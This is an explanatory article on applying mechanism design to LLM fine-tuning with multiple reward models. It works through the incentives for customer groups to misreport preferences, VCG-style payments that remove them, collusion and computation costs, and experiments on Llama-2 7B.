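# Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models

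## One model for several groups: the setting and the game

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for joint decisions among people who know their own wishes and may lie about them. Auctions are its best-known application. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply it to the training of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They imagine a provider that trains one model for several groups of customers at once. Each group tells the provider what it wants from the model, and the provider combines these wishes. A group that lies may get a model it likes better. The authors work out when lying benefits a group, and what the provider would have to charge to remove that benefit.

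### Training a model on a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model that shifts these probabilities. A common way to shift them towards responses people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score that should be higher the more people would like it. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

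The reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, since it is learned from a limited number of comparisons. A language model that trains against it for long enough tends to produce strange responses that score well but that nobody likes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new model moves away from the initial model, meaning the language model as it was before this round of fine-tuning. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the new model produces. The divergence is zero if the two models agree everywhere, and large if the new model often gives responses that the initial model almost never gave. A multiplier, written λ, sets the strength of the penalty.

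### Why several groups would share a model

Ordinary RLHF uses one reward model, as though everyone wanted the same thing. Sun and colleagues consider groups that want different things, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. A legal department might want complete, hedged answers, while a sales department wants short, friendly ones. Each group could in principle have its own model, but every model needs separate training and maintenance, and an organization may want all its staff to use the same system. If the groups share a model, someone has to decide how far it should follow each group's preferences.

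Economists have begun to treat this as part of their field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a chapter on RLHF and AI alignment, with one section on whose preferences count and another on mechanism design for feedback.

### The RLHF Game

Sun and colleagues call their setting the RLHF Game. It has a provider, an initial model and several groups, and runs in four steps.

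1. The provider announces two rules. The training rule turns the groups' reports into one fine-tuned model. The payment rule turns the same reports into a charge for each group.
2. Each group $i$ reports a reward model $\text{rm}_i$ and a group size $w_i$, the number of its members.
3. The provider applies the training rule to the reports and the initial model, and trains a single model.
4. Each group pays its charge and receives the model.

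The provider cannot verify the reports. A group may submit a reward model that misrepresents its preferences, overstate its membership, or do both. Each group knows the two rules before it reports, so it can work out what it would gain or lose by lying. In the last step, every group receives the same model. The game is therefore less like an auction, where one bidder wins the item, and more like a town choosing where to build a bridge, where everyone shares the result but each group wants it close to home.

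Whether a lie pays depends on what a group gets out of the model. Write $\text{LLM}_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $x$. A group's valuation of that model is the average reward one of its members gets from the model's responses, scored by the group's true reward model:

$$v_i(\theta; \text{rm}_i) = \sum_x \text{LLM}_\theta(x)\,\text{rm}_i(x).$$

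Its utility is its size times its valuation, minus its payment:

$$u_i = w_i\, v_i(\theta; \text{rm}_i) - p_i.$$

This second formula uses the group's true size and reward model, regardless of what the group reported to the provider. The report affects the group's utility only through the trained model and the payment the provider charges.

A pair of rules is strategyproof if honest reporting is best for each group whatever the others report, so no group needs to predict what the others will do. The paper's term for this is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC). This is more demanding than requiring honesty to be best only when everyone else is honest too. Under that weaker standard, a group that distrusted the others would have a reason to consider misreporting.

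### What the provider maximizes

Most of the results concern one family of training rules, the SW-Max rules. SW stands for social welfare, the economist's name for the total benefit to everyone involved. An SW-Max rule picks the model that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i(\theta; \text{rm}_i) \;-\; D_f(\text{LLM}_\theta, \text{LLM}_{\text{init}}),$$

where the reward models and sizes are now the reported ones. The first term adds up the groups' valuations, each weighted by the group's size. The second is the penalty for moving away from the initial model. No group's valuation includes this penalty; it enters the sum from the provider's side. Rules that do not add valuations up, such as one that maximizes the valuation of the worst-off group, are not SW-Max rules.

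The penalty can take various forms. In general it is

$$D_f = \sum_x \text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\text{LLM}_\theta(x)}{\text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$, that is, one whose slope rises as the ratio rises. Choosing $f(t) = \lambda t \log t$ gives the KL divergence times λ.

With the KL penalty the best model has an exact formula, and a short derivation produces it. The provider is dividing a fixed total probability of 1 among the responses. At the best division, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can bring no gain, so the marginal value of probability must be equal across responses. For response $x$ that marginal value is its weighted score, minus the marginal cost of the penalty:

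$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{rm}_i(x) - \lambda \log\frac{\text{LLM}_\theta(x)}{\text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)} - \lambda = \mu,$$

with the same constant $\mu$ for every $x$. Solving for the new probability gives

$$\text{LLM}_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i\,\text{rm}_i(x)\right).$$

The provider multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted score, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

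Suppose a provider fine-tunes one model for two small clinics. For a question that patients often send, the initial model gives a brief answer half the time and a cautious one half the time. The first clinic has three doctors, who score the brief answer 1 and the cautious one 0.4. The second has two doctors, who score the brief answer 0.2 and the cautious one 1. The weighted score of the brief answer is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4, and that of the cautious answer is 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 1 = 3.2. With λ = 1, the brief answer becomes exp(0.2), or about 1.22, times as likely as the cautious one, so its probability rises from 50% to 55%. Training for the first clinic alone would have raised it to 86%, and training for the second alone would have lowered it to 17%.

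Under the shared model, a doctor at the first clinic gets an average reward of 0.73 and a doctor at the second gets 0.56. Before payments, the clinics' utilities are therefore 3 × 0.73 = 2.19 and 2 × 0.56 = 1.12. Each clinic would like to move the 55% toward its own preference, and can see from the formula how to do so by changing its report.

Lowering λ to 0.1 raises the brief answer to 88% with the same two reports, because a weaker penalty lets a small lead in the weighted score largely determine the answer. Keeping λ = 1 but having ten times as many doctors at each clinic would have the same effect, since the formula depends on group size and λ only through their ratio. Group sizes therefore affect the balance between groups, and larger groups also move the model further from its starting point, all else equal.

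The χ² divergence, given by $f(t) = \lambda (t-1)^2$, is also a tractable penalty. Under it, a response's probability changes linearly with its weighted score, rather than exponentially as with the KL penalty. If $S(x)$ is the weighted score and $\bar S$ its average under the initial model, the new probability is $\text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)\,\bigl(1 + (S(x) - \bar S)/2\lambda\bigr)$. A small enough λ would make this negative for low-scoring responses, so the paper assumes that λ is large enough to keep every probability positive. The KL formula needs no such condition, because an exponential is always positive.

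### What the setting takes for granted

Several assumptions hold this together, and some of them do more work than others.

Rewards are non-negative and share a common scale. The paper treats two versions of this scale: either the highest score in each reward model is 1, or all the scores in it sum to 1. Without such a limit, a group could outweigh the others by multiplying its scores by a thousand. With it, a group's weight depends on its reported size and how it distributes its scores. If the highest score must be 1, a group that is happy with many responses can give each of them a 1. But if the scores must sum to 1, that group has to divide the total among those responses, while a group with a single favourite can give it the whole total. In either version, a group that does not care gives every response the same score. Such a report has no effect on training, however large the group,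 because it multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

The members of a group share one reward model, and the group acts as a single player. The analysis therefore doesn't cover disagreement within a group or who speaks for it.

The derivation above assumes that the model can express any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Under these assumptions, it can use probabilities directly, ignore the billions of parameters that produce them, and treat each prompt separately. In a real network, the same parameters serve all prompts, so a change that improves one answer may make another worse. Real training also doesn't reliably reach the optimum. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting point, and can settle on a worse solution with no outward sign. The formula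 is therefore best read as the target of training.

A group's utility is a sum of reward scores minus a payment, which makes sense only if one unit of reward is worth one unit of money to every group. Economists routinely make this kind of assumption, and it may be tolerable when the groups are firms buying a service. It matters more when the groups are sections of the public with unequal means.

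### From preprint to conference paper

The first version of the paper appeared as a preprint in May 2024. Later that year, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* at a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The workshop was about pluralistic alignment, the attempt to align AI systems with people whose values and preferences differ. The final version, which has six authors, one more than the workshop paper, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. Unlike the 2024 abstracts, its abstract mentions experiments on trained language models.

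The central claim about lying became more careful between versions. In an older abstract, still in the NeurIPS 2024 listing of *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, the authors criticize earlier research for concentrating on how well methods of combining preferences perform and neglecting the motive to misreport. They call truth-telling without payments "a strictly dominated strategy under a wide range of training rules". A strategy is strictly dominated if one other strategy beats it no matter what everyone else does, so on this account a group could pick one lie in advance and be sure of gaining. The workshop abstract makes a milder claim, repeated in the 2025 paper, that honest reporting under SW-Max rules without payments is "sub-optimal" in most circumstances. In those circumstances some lie still does better than the truth, but which one may depend on what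 the other groups report.

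## Why groups exaggerate, and the payment that removes the gain

The smallest case in which a group can gain by lying has two possible responses, A and B, and two groups with one member each. The initial model gives each response half the time, and the provider uses the KL penalty with λ = 1. Group 1's rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, written (1, 0.5). Group 2's true rewards are (0.2, 1).

If both groups are honest, A has a total score of 1.2 and B has 1.5. The formula for the best model then gives A a probability of 0.426. Group 1's valuation is 0.426 × 1 + 0.574 × 0.5 = 0.713, and group 2's is 0.660.

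Now suppose group 1 reports (1, 0). It still ranks A first but claims that B is worthless. B's total score drops to 1.0, below A's, and the probability of A rises to 0.550. Under group 1's true rewards, the new model's valuation is 0.775. Group 1 gains 0.062 by lying, and group 2 loses 0.099.

Group 2 can also gain by exaggerating in the other direction. Reporting (0, 1) raises its valuation from 0.660 to 0.698 if group 1 is honest, and from 0.560 to 0.600 if group 1 exaggerates. Each group therefore does best to exaggerate as far as it can, whatever the other does. When both do so, their reports cancel and the model stays at 50/50. The provider's objective, scored with the true rewards, falls from 1.361 to 1.350, which is the value of the initial model, so the entire gain from training is lost. Compared with honesty, group 1 is still better off, with 0.750, and group 2 is worse off, with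 0.600. If only group 1 lies, the objective drops to 1.330, and the provider would have done better not to train.

### When a lie is certain to pay

Sun and colleagues prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes an SW-Max rule, no payments, and a trained model that gives every response a positive probability. It considers only lies about a group's reward model, not about its size. A group that scores all responses equally has no reason to lie, since every model has the same value to it. But if a group likes some responses more than others and scores its least-liked response above zero, it can always gain by reporting a lower score for that response.

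The proof starts from the condition that, for the best model, each response's weighted score minus the slope of the penalty at that response must equal the same constant μ. Suppose the highest score must be 1 and the group slightly lowers the score of its least-liked response.

1. The weighted scores of all the other responses are unchanged, so only a change in μ can move their probabilities, and it moves them all in the same direction.
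2. They cannot all fall or stay where they were. That would require μ to be at least as high as before, and the least-liked response, whose score has dropped, would then fall too. The probabilities would add up to less than 1.
3. The other responses therefore all become more likely, and the least-liked one becomes less likely.
4. Probability has moved from the response the group likes least to responses it likes at least as much, including some it likes more. Its average reward goes up.

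If the scores must instead sum to 1, the group lowers the score of its least-liked response and adds the difference to its favourite's score. The favourite then becomes more likely and the least-liked response less likely, while the other responses either all become more likely or all become less likely. The group benefits in both cases, because probability moves either from the least-liked response to all the others or from all the others to the favourite.

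The group can construct this lie from its own scores alone, without knowing what the other groups want, what they will report or how large they are. Honest reporting is a strictly dominated strategy for such a group.

The argument relies on a penalty whose slope keeps rising as a response becomes more likely, as with KL and χ². Total variation, $f(r) = \lambda|r-1|$, which Sun and colleagues also list as a possible penalty, has a constant slope on either side of 1. With λ = 1, each unit of probability moved between A and B would add 2 to the penalty and at most 0.3 to the reward, so the model in the example would stay at 50/50 whether group 1 reported (1, 0.5) or (1, 0). Group 1 would gain nothing by exaggerating, but only because the model barely responds to any group's preferences.

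### Groups with a score of zero

A group whose lowest score is already zero cannot lower it further. It may still be able to lie about the responses in between, and Theorem 4.3 gives conditions under which this pays. The penalty function $f$ must have a continuous second derivative that stays above some positive number. (The KL penalty qualifies because the ratio of new to old probability is bounded when there are finitely many responses.) Writing θ for the model that results from an honest report, Sun and colleagues define for each response $z$

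$$t(z) = \sum_x \frac{\bigl(\text{rm}_i(z) - \text{rm}_i(x)\bigr)\,\text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)}{f''\!\left(\text{LLM}_\theta(x)/\text{LLM}_{\text{init}}(x)\right)}.$$

The sign of $t(z)$ tells the group whether it would gain from a slightly higher or a slightly lower score for $z$. The expression looks forbidding, but under the KL penalty $f''(r) = \lambda/r$, and it collapses to

$$t(z) = \frac{\text{rm}_i(z) - v_i(\theta; \text{rm}_i)}{\lambda}.$$

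The group should overstate how much it likes a response that is better than what it now gets on average, and understate how much it likes one that is worse.

The full theorem, in the paper's appendix, also requires that the group have room to change its scores. If the highest score must be 1, the group needs a response with a true score strictly between 0 and 1 for which $t$ is not zero. If the scores must sum to 1, the group has to offset any change to one score by changing others. It can then gain by lowering the score of an in-between response with negative $t$ and raising that of its favourite. It can also gain by raising the score of a response with positive $t$ and lowering that of one it likes no better, provided a further condition holds. Under the KL penalty, the response whose score it raises must currently be the more likely of the two.

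Whether a group gains by overstating or understating a reward can depend on what the other groups report. Add a third response, C, let the initial model give each response a third of the time, and take a one-member group with true rewards (1, 0.5, 0). Suppose a rival group with two members reports (0, 0, 1). If the first group is honest, its valuation is 0.301, so B, at 0.5, is better than average. Reporting (1, 1, 0) raises the valuation to 0.318, while reporting (1, 0, 0) lowers it to 0.290. If the rival group instead reports (1, 0, 0), the first group's honest valuation is 0.920, and B is worse than average. Reporting (1, 0, 0) then raises the valuation to 0.932, while reporting (1, 1, 0) lowers it to 0.901. No single lie works in both cases, so honesty is not strictly dominated for this group, and the milder word "sub-optimal" in the 2025 abstract by Sun and colleagues is accurate.

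Some groups can't gain by exaggerating. With two responses and true rewards of (1, 0), the honest report already puts the scores as far apart as the scale allows, and any other report would make the response the group prefers less likely. The shortened theorem in the body of the paper omits the requirement that some score fall between 0 and 1, so taken literally it would wrongly apply to this group. Under the KL penalty with a highest score of 1, the same is true for any number of responses, as long as the group scores each of them either 0 or 1. The group can't raise the ones or lower the zeros, and any other change leaves it worse off.

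Sun and colleagues argue that their condition for a profitable lie is very likely to hold. This is convincing for finely graded reward models, since a group would escape the condition only if it scored every in-between response at exactly its current average. It is less convincing for groups that only sort responses into acceptable and unacceptable. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, credited to Kleine Buening and colleagues, about labelers, the people who compare responses for RLHF. Labelers whose choices are partly random can steer the model by changing how often they choose each response. But if a labeler can misstate only which response is better, and not how strongly they prefer it, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule. Labelers give comparisons rather than whole reward models, but they too can manipulate the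 result by misstating the strength of their preferences.

### Charging for the effect on others

Economists have long known that such lies are hard to prevent without money. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* presents the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that choose among three or more options based on people's rankings. If people may hold any ranking and every option can win, the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship. The theorem does not apply directly to the RLHF Game, which restricts preferences and lets the provider mix responses. Sun and colleagues nevertheless use Nisan's solution, measuring preferences in money and charging for influence.

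In the textbook case, a seller auctions one item. If the seller gives it free to whoever claims to value it most, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays their own bid, bidders understate its value to them. In Vickrey's auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what they pay if they do. That price also equals the value the runner-up loses by not getting the item, which they would have won if the winner had not taken part. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to other joint decisions. It chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes to everyone else.

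An SW-Max rule doesn't quite fit this template, because it maximizes total value minus a penalty. Sun and colleagues therefore use the affine maximizer payment. Define the others' objective as the valuations of all groups except group $i$, weighted by size, minus the penalty:

$$O_{-i}(\theta) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, v_j(\theta; \text{rm}_j) - D_f(\text{LLM}_\theta, \text{LLM}_{\text{init}}).$$

The charge is the highest value this objective could reach if the provider trained without group $i$, minus its value at the model $\theta^*$ that the provider actually trains:

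$$p_i = \max_\theta O_{-i}(\theta) - O_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

The payment has to include the penalty, even though no group cares about it. If the provider charged group 1 only for the fall in group 2's valuation, an honest group 1 would pay 0.092 and have a utility of 0.620. By claiming to be indifferent, with a report of (1, 1), it would pay nothing and have a utility of 0.655. It would do even better by reporting (0, 1), the reverse of its real preference. The provider would then pay group 1 0.135, and the group's utility would be 0.705. This happens because the two groups' true rewards add up to more for B than for A, and only the penalty keeps the model from giving B far more often. Without the penalty in the charge, group 1 gains by pushing the model towards B, and the charge doesn't account for how far the model moves.

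In an example about a government deciding whether to build a bridge, Nisan treats the government as an extra player whose known valuation is minus the cost of construction. The sum of all valuations then includes that cost, so the ordinary VCG argument applies. The provider in the RLHF Game can be treated the same way, with minus the penalty as its valuation. Nisan also gives the general payment for rules that add such a fixed term for each outcome, which he calls affine maximizers. The payment that Sun and colleagues propose is a direct application of this established theory to fine-tuning.

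### Why honesty is then best

Take any group $i$ and hold the other groups' reports fixed, whether they are true or false. Let $\theta'$ be the model that the provider trains after group $i$ submits some report. Writing out the charge in the group's utility gives

$$u_i = \Bigl[\,w_i\, v_i(\theta'; \text{rm}_i) + O_{-i}(\theta')\Bigr] - \max_\theta O_{-i}(\theta).$$

The last term is the best the provider could do for the other groups without group $i$, so group $i$'s report can't change it. The bracket is the provider's entire objective, computed with group $i$'s true size and rewards. The group therefore wants the provider to train a model that maximizes the bracket. If the group reports honestly, the SW-Max rule does this, so no other report can give the group a higher utility. This is the strategyproof part of the paper's Proposition 4.4.

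In the example, training for group 2 alone would give A a probability of 0.310 and the others' objective a value of 0.678. Group 1 pays for any fall below that. Its possible reports have the following results when group 2 reports (0.2, 1):

| Group 1's report | Probability of A | Valuation | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.310 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.655 |
| (1, 0.75) | 0.366 | 0.683 | 0.007 | 0.676 |
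| (1, 0.5), honest | 0.426 | 0.713 | 0.030 | 0.683 |
| (1, 0.25) | 0.488 | 0.744 | 0.068 | 0.675 |
| (1, 0) | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.123 | 0.652 |

Group 1 can still get a model it likes better by exaggerating, but its payment rises by more than its valuation. Changing its report from the honest one to (1, 0) raises its valuation by 0.062 and its payment by 0.093. The net loss of 0.031 equals the fall in the whole objective from 1.361 to 1.330, as the utility formula implies. Understating its preference lowers group 1's payment, but lowers its valuation of the model by more.

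The table shows the price group 1 would pay for each possible model once the other groups have reported. The provider trains the model that, according to group 1's report, suits it best at those prices. Nisan proves that every strategyproof mechanism with payments has this structure. A false report from group 1 can change which model the provider trains, but not the price of any given model.

Both groups pay. If group 2 reports honestly, it pays 0.079, more than twice as much as group 1, although each has one member. Training for group 1 alone would have given A a probability of 0.622, so group 2's presence moves the model further than group 1's does and harms the other group more.

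### False group sizes

The proof does not assume that the group reports its size truthfully, so it also covers lies about size. Suppose group 1 reports its honest scores but claims two members. Its weighted scores become 2 × (1, 0.5) = (2, 1), which favour A over B by 1, as the report (1, 0) does. The provider therefore trains the same model as it would under that report. It also charges the same 0.123, because the charge depends only on the model and on the other groups' reports. Group 1's utility is 0.652, the same as when it misreports its scores as (1, 0).

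This part of the result depends on how a group weighs money against rewards. In the RLHF Game, a group's utility adds up the rewards of all its members, so a hospital with 200 doctors values an improvement 200 times as much as a single doctor would. A manager who instead weighed the hospital's total payment against the benefit to the average doctor could gain by reporting a smaller staff.

### The need for an exact optimum

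The last step of the proof requires the provider to find the best model, not just a good one. Suppose training stops early, so that the model reflects only half the difference in total score between A and B. With honest reports, A ends up at 0.463 when it should be at 0.426. Group 1 can correct this by reporting (1, 0.8), which doubles the difference from 0.3 to 0.6, so the half-finished training puts A at 0.426. The lie raises group 1's utility by only about 0.003, but even that small gain means an honest report is no longer its best option.

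For this reason, *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) rejects VCG for a closely related problem, in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply and the platform maximizes the sum of their rewards minus a KL penalty. The paper argues that the exact optimum over all possible replies is intractable to compute, and that VCG loses its guarantee without it. Its auction, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidate replies and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on the advertisers' rewards and on how likely the original model was to produce each reply. MOSAIC uses a different payment formula, due to the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, which keeps truthful reporting optimal even when there are too few candidates to approximate the best distribution.

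## What the payment guarantees, what it costs to compute, and how it was tested

A provider might want a different payment rule that is easier to compute or raises more money, while still making honesty the best choice. Sun and colleagues show that, under the KL and χ² penalties, any two payment rules that make an SW-Max rule strategyproof differ, for each group, only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. Economists call this property payment equivalence, and it leaves the provider few alternatives.

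### Why the payment is nearly unique

The two-response example shows where this comes from. With group 2 reporting (0.2, 1), a report of (1, 0.5) from group 1 gives A a probability of 0.426, and a report of (1, 0.25) gives it 0.488. If group 1's true rewards are (1, 0.5), switching to the second report raises its valuation by 0.031, so the second report must cost at least 0.031 more than the first to deter the switch. If its true rewards are (1, 0.25), switching to the first report lowers its valuation by 0.046, so the second report can cost at most 0.046 more, or the group would lie to save money. Adding the report (1, 0.375), halfway between them, narrows the range to between 0.035 and 0.043. Smaller and smaller steps narrow it to a single number, 0.039, which is the difference under the affine maximizer payment.

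The argument works only if the model changes gradually when the reports do, which the paper proves for the KL and χ² penalties. It also needs a path of small steps between any two reports. Scores can change by small steps, but group sizes cannot because they are whole numbers. Theorem 4.9 and Corollary 4.10 solve this problem with the indifferent report, which has no effect on the model whatever size the group claims. The charge for this report must therefore also be the same for every size, or a truly indifferent group would claim the size with the lowest charge. The path can run from any report to the indifferent one, switch to another size there without changing the charge, and continue to any report of the new size.

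A group that reports indifference pays zero under the affine maximizer payment. Any other strategyproof payment equals this payment plus an amount that the group's report can't affect. If that amount were negative, the provider would have to pay the group whenever it reported indifference. So a strategyproof payment that is never negative is always at least as high as the affine maximizer payment, which is the first half of Theorem 4.11. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, similarly shows that VCG is the only auction mechanism that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, always picks the most valuable outcome, and has no payments by or to losing bidders.

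The second half of the theorem limits how much the provider can add to a group's payment if honest groups must never end up with negative utility. The proof uses a case in which the initial model almost never gives the one response a group likes, and the other groups prefer the alternative. The group gets almost nothing from the model, so the provider can add almost nothing to its payment. In the two-response example, by contrast, the provider could add up to 0.427 to group 1's payment of 0.030 without giving an honest group 1 negative utility, whatever its true preferences. The theorem determines how a group's payment varies with its report, but often does not determine the payment's overall level.

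### What honest groups gain, and what the provider earns

An honest group always does at least as well as it would if it received for free the model that the provider would have trained without it. The provider could have picked that model, so the one it does pick scores at least as high on the provider's objective, and the group's utility rises with that objective. In the example, group 1 gets 0.683 instead of 0.655, and group 2 gets 0.580 instead of 0.502.

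Both groups would nevertheless prefer that the provider had not trained the model. By the paper's formulas, the initial model without payments would give them utilities of 0.750 and 0.600. Training raises the provider's objective by only 0.011, because the groups want opposite changes to the model, while the groups pay a total of 0.109. Neither group can avoid this loss by staying out, since the provider would then train for the other one. Groups that agree do better. For example, if both had rewards of (0.2, 1), each would pay 0.053 and have a utility of 0.813, against 0.600 with the initial model.

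Groups pay even when they agree perfectly. Under the KL penalty, a group's payment equals λ times the KL divergence of the trained model from the model the provider would have trained without that group. Each group therefore pays for how far it moves the model, even in a direction the others like, because it moves the model further from its starting point than the others alone would have chosen.

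The paper's introduction describes the payments as a way to share the cost of training, but the payment formula doesn't include that cost. If there are twenty groups with rewards (0.2, 1) instead of two, and λ is raised tenfold to keep the trained model the same, the groups' combined valuation is 17.3, but their payments total only 0.09, slightly less than two groups paid. Each group has so little influence on the model that it pays almost nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom consider low revenue a decisive reason to reject VCG in most practical auctions. In one of their examples, two bidders each win a radio licence worth $2 billion to them and pay nothing, even though a rival would pay $2 billion for the pair. A fine-tuning provider could add a fixed fee, as long as the fee did not depend on the group's own report or drive groups away.

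### Collusion and false identities

Strategyproofness protects the provider against one group misreporting alone, but not against groups that collude. In a variant of the licence example, the rival still offers $2 billion for the pair, but the other two bidders value a single licence at only $0.5 billion each and should lose. If both bid $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because each one's inflated bid matches the rival's offer and so makes the other appear to cause no loss. A single bidder can do the same by bidding under two names.

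Both tricks work in the RLHF Game. Suppose two one-member groups with true rewards (1, 0.5) share a model with a third group that reports (0.2, 1). If the first two report honestly, A has a probability of 0.550 and each of them has a utility of 0.744. Neither could gain by exaggerating alone, but if they agree to report (1, 0), A's probability rises to 0.769 and each one's utility rises to 0.781, even after higher payments.

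A group can gain even more by using false identities. In the original two-group example, group 1 could register as ten separate groups, each with one member and the honest rewards (1, 0.5). A's probability would rise to 0.985, the ten payments would total 0.022, and group 1's utility would be 0.971 instead of 0.683. If it claimed ten members under a single name, it would pay 1.08 and its utility would be –0.09. Splitting also helps a group that invents no members. A real two-member group with these rewards would pay 0.123 as one group but a total of 0.062 as two groups of one, for the same model.

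Ausubel and Milgrom prove that these weaknesses disappear in auctions where every bidder regards the items as substitutes. That condition applies to dividing items among bidders, so it does not help when everyone receives the same model. The provider therefore has to check who is behind each report, which is feasible with a city's hospitals but much harder with anonymous members of the public. Even among known customers, identity checks do not stop two departments from coordinating their reports.

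### Computing the charge

Each group's charge depends on a model trained without that group, so *n* groups require *n* training runs besides the one that produces the final model. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts, both of which search a smaller set of models for the one that would have served the other groups best.

One shortcut needs no extra training because it uses the intermediate models that developers usually save during the main training run. Payments are never negative because the final model is in the set. But a group's report affects which models the provider saves, so honesty may no longer be best. The authors argue that this dependence is too complex to exploit easily in practice, but it is easy to exploit in the two-response example. Suppose training moves A's probability steadily from 0.5 to its final value. If group 1 is honest, the final model, at 0.426, is the best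 of the saved models for group 2, so group 1 pays nothing and has a utility of 0.713. If group 1 instead reports (1, 0.2), the two responses have equal total scores and the model stays at 0.5. Group 1 still pays nothing, but its utility rises to 0.750. Finding this exact lie requires knowing group 2's report, but any smaller exaggeration in the same direction would also have raised group 1's utility.

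The other shortcut trains a separate model without each group, but stops early. The group's report can't influence that run, so honest reporting remains optimal as long as the provider finds the exact optimum for the main model. This takes less compute than full retraining, though the amount still grows with the number of groups. Payments may be negative, because the final model can serve the other groups better than a partly trained model made only for them. If the shortened run for group 2 reflected only a quarter of the difference between group 2's scores, that run would give A a probability of 0.450, and the provider would owe group 1 about 0.014.

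With the KL penalty, the formula for the best model offers a route that needs no retraining. Removing a group from that formula means dividing each response's probability by the factor that the group contributed and rescaling. The exact charge is then

$$p_i = w_i\,v_i(\theta^*; \text{rm}_i) + \lambda \log \sum_x \text{LLM}_{\theta^*}(x)\, e^{-w_i\,\text{rm}_i(x)/\lambda},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the final model and the size and rewards are the reported ones. For an honest group 1 this gives 0.713 – 0.683 = 0.030, as before. The provider could in principle estimate both terms by sampling responses from the final model and scoring them. In practice the second term can be very hard to estimate. For a group with ten members and λ = 0.1, a response scored 0 weighs e¹⁰⁰ times as much as one scored 1, so the result may depend on responses that the model almost never gives. The formula also requires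 the trained model to be the exact optimum.

A payment that takes less computation and keeps the same guarantees may not exist. Corollary 4.13 shows that any payment that is strategyproof, never negative and never leaves an honest group with negative utility must come arbitrarily close to the affine maximizer payment in some cases. Sun and colleagues leave open whether this rules out a computationally efficient method.

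### Errors in the reward models

Theorem 4.12 drops the assumption that the provider uses exactly the rewards each group reports. If the two differ by at most ε on every response, group $i$, of size $w_i$, can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by lying about its rewards. Such errors change the group's total valuation of any given model by at most $w_i\varepsilon$, so the provider may overrate the model it picks by that much and underrate a better one by the same amount. Errors in the other groups' rewards don't add to the bound, because the provider uses the same faulty versions in training and in the charge, and group $i$ can't influence them.

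For a hospital with 200 doctors and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 4 units of reward, or 0.02 per doctor. The paper concludes that a group will tend to be honest if the effort of working out its best lie outweighs the bound. That reasoning is weaker for large groups, since the bound grows with group size but the effort of finding a lie may not. In the two-response example, an ε of 0.031 is enough to make the bound as large as group 1's entire gain from its most extreme lie if nothing were charged.

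The condition that the error be small on *every* response is hard to meet, because a reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and far off on strange ones. The comparisons it learns from are also unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent ratings were biased in particular directions. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If a reward model scored from 0 to 1 had an error that large, the bound would be about 0.26 per member, too loose to offer much assurance.

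More feedback may reduce the problem. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), a paper on resource allocation, cites an earlier result that VCG encourages truthful numerical feedback in the limit as feedback accumulates.

### Tests on language models

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. In one test, the model answered users' requests, and one group valued harmless answers while the other valued humorous ones. In the other test, it summarized Reddit posts, and one group valued faithfulness to the post while the other valued the summary's general quality. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

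The experiment used a set of candidate models instead of a new training run for every combination of reports. The candidates were made by averaging, in various proportions, the weights of two models, each trained on a single reward model. The provider then picked the candidate with the highest SW-Max objective value, using the KL penalty.

Group 1 misreported in two ways. In the first, it multiplied its size by a factor α, which requires no knowledge of the other group. In the second, it reported β times its own rewards plus (1 – β) times the other group's. When β is above 1, this subtracts some of the other group's rewards, so group 1 pretends to dislike whatever the other group likes. Both methods raised group 1's valuation, which confirms that lying would benefit it if the provider charged nothing. But its payment also rose, and honest reporting gave it the highest utility in every setting.

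Honest reporting was certain to do best in these experiments because the proof of strategyproofness covers their setup. The provider compared a fixed list of models and found the exact best one, both for all the groups together and for the groups other than group 1. Any other result would have meant an error in the code. The experiments do give a sense of how much groups stand to gain or lose with real reward models.

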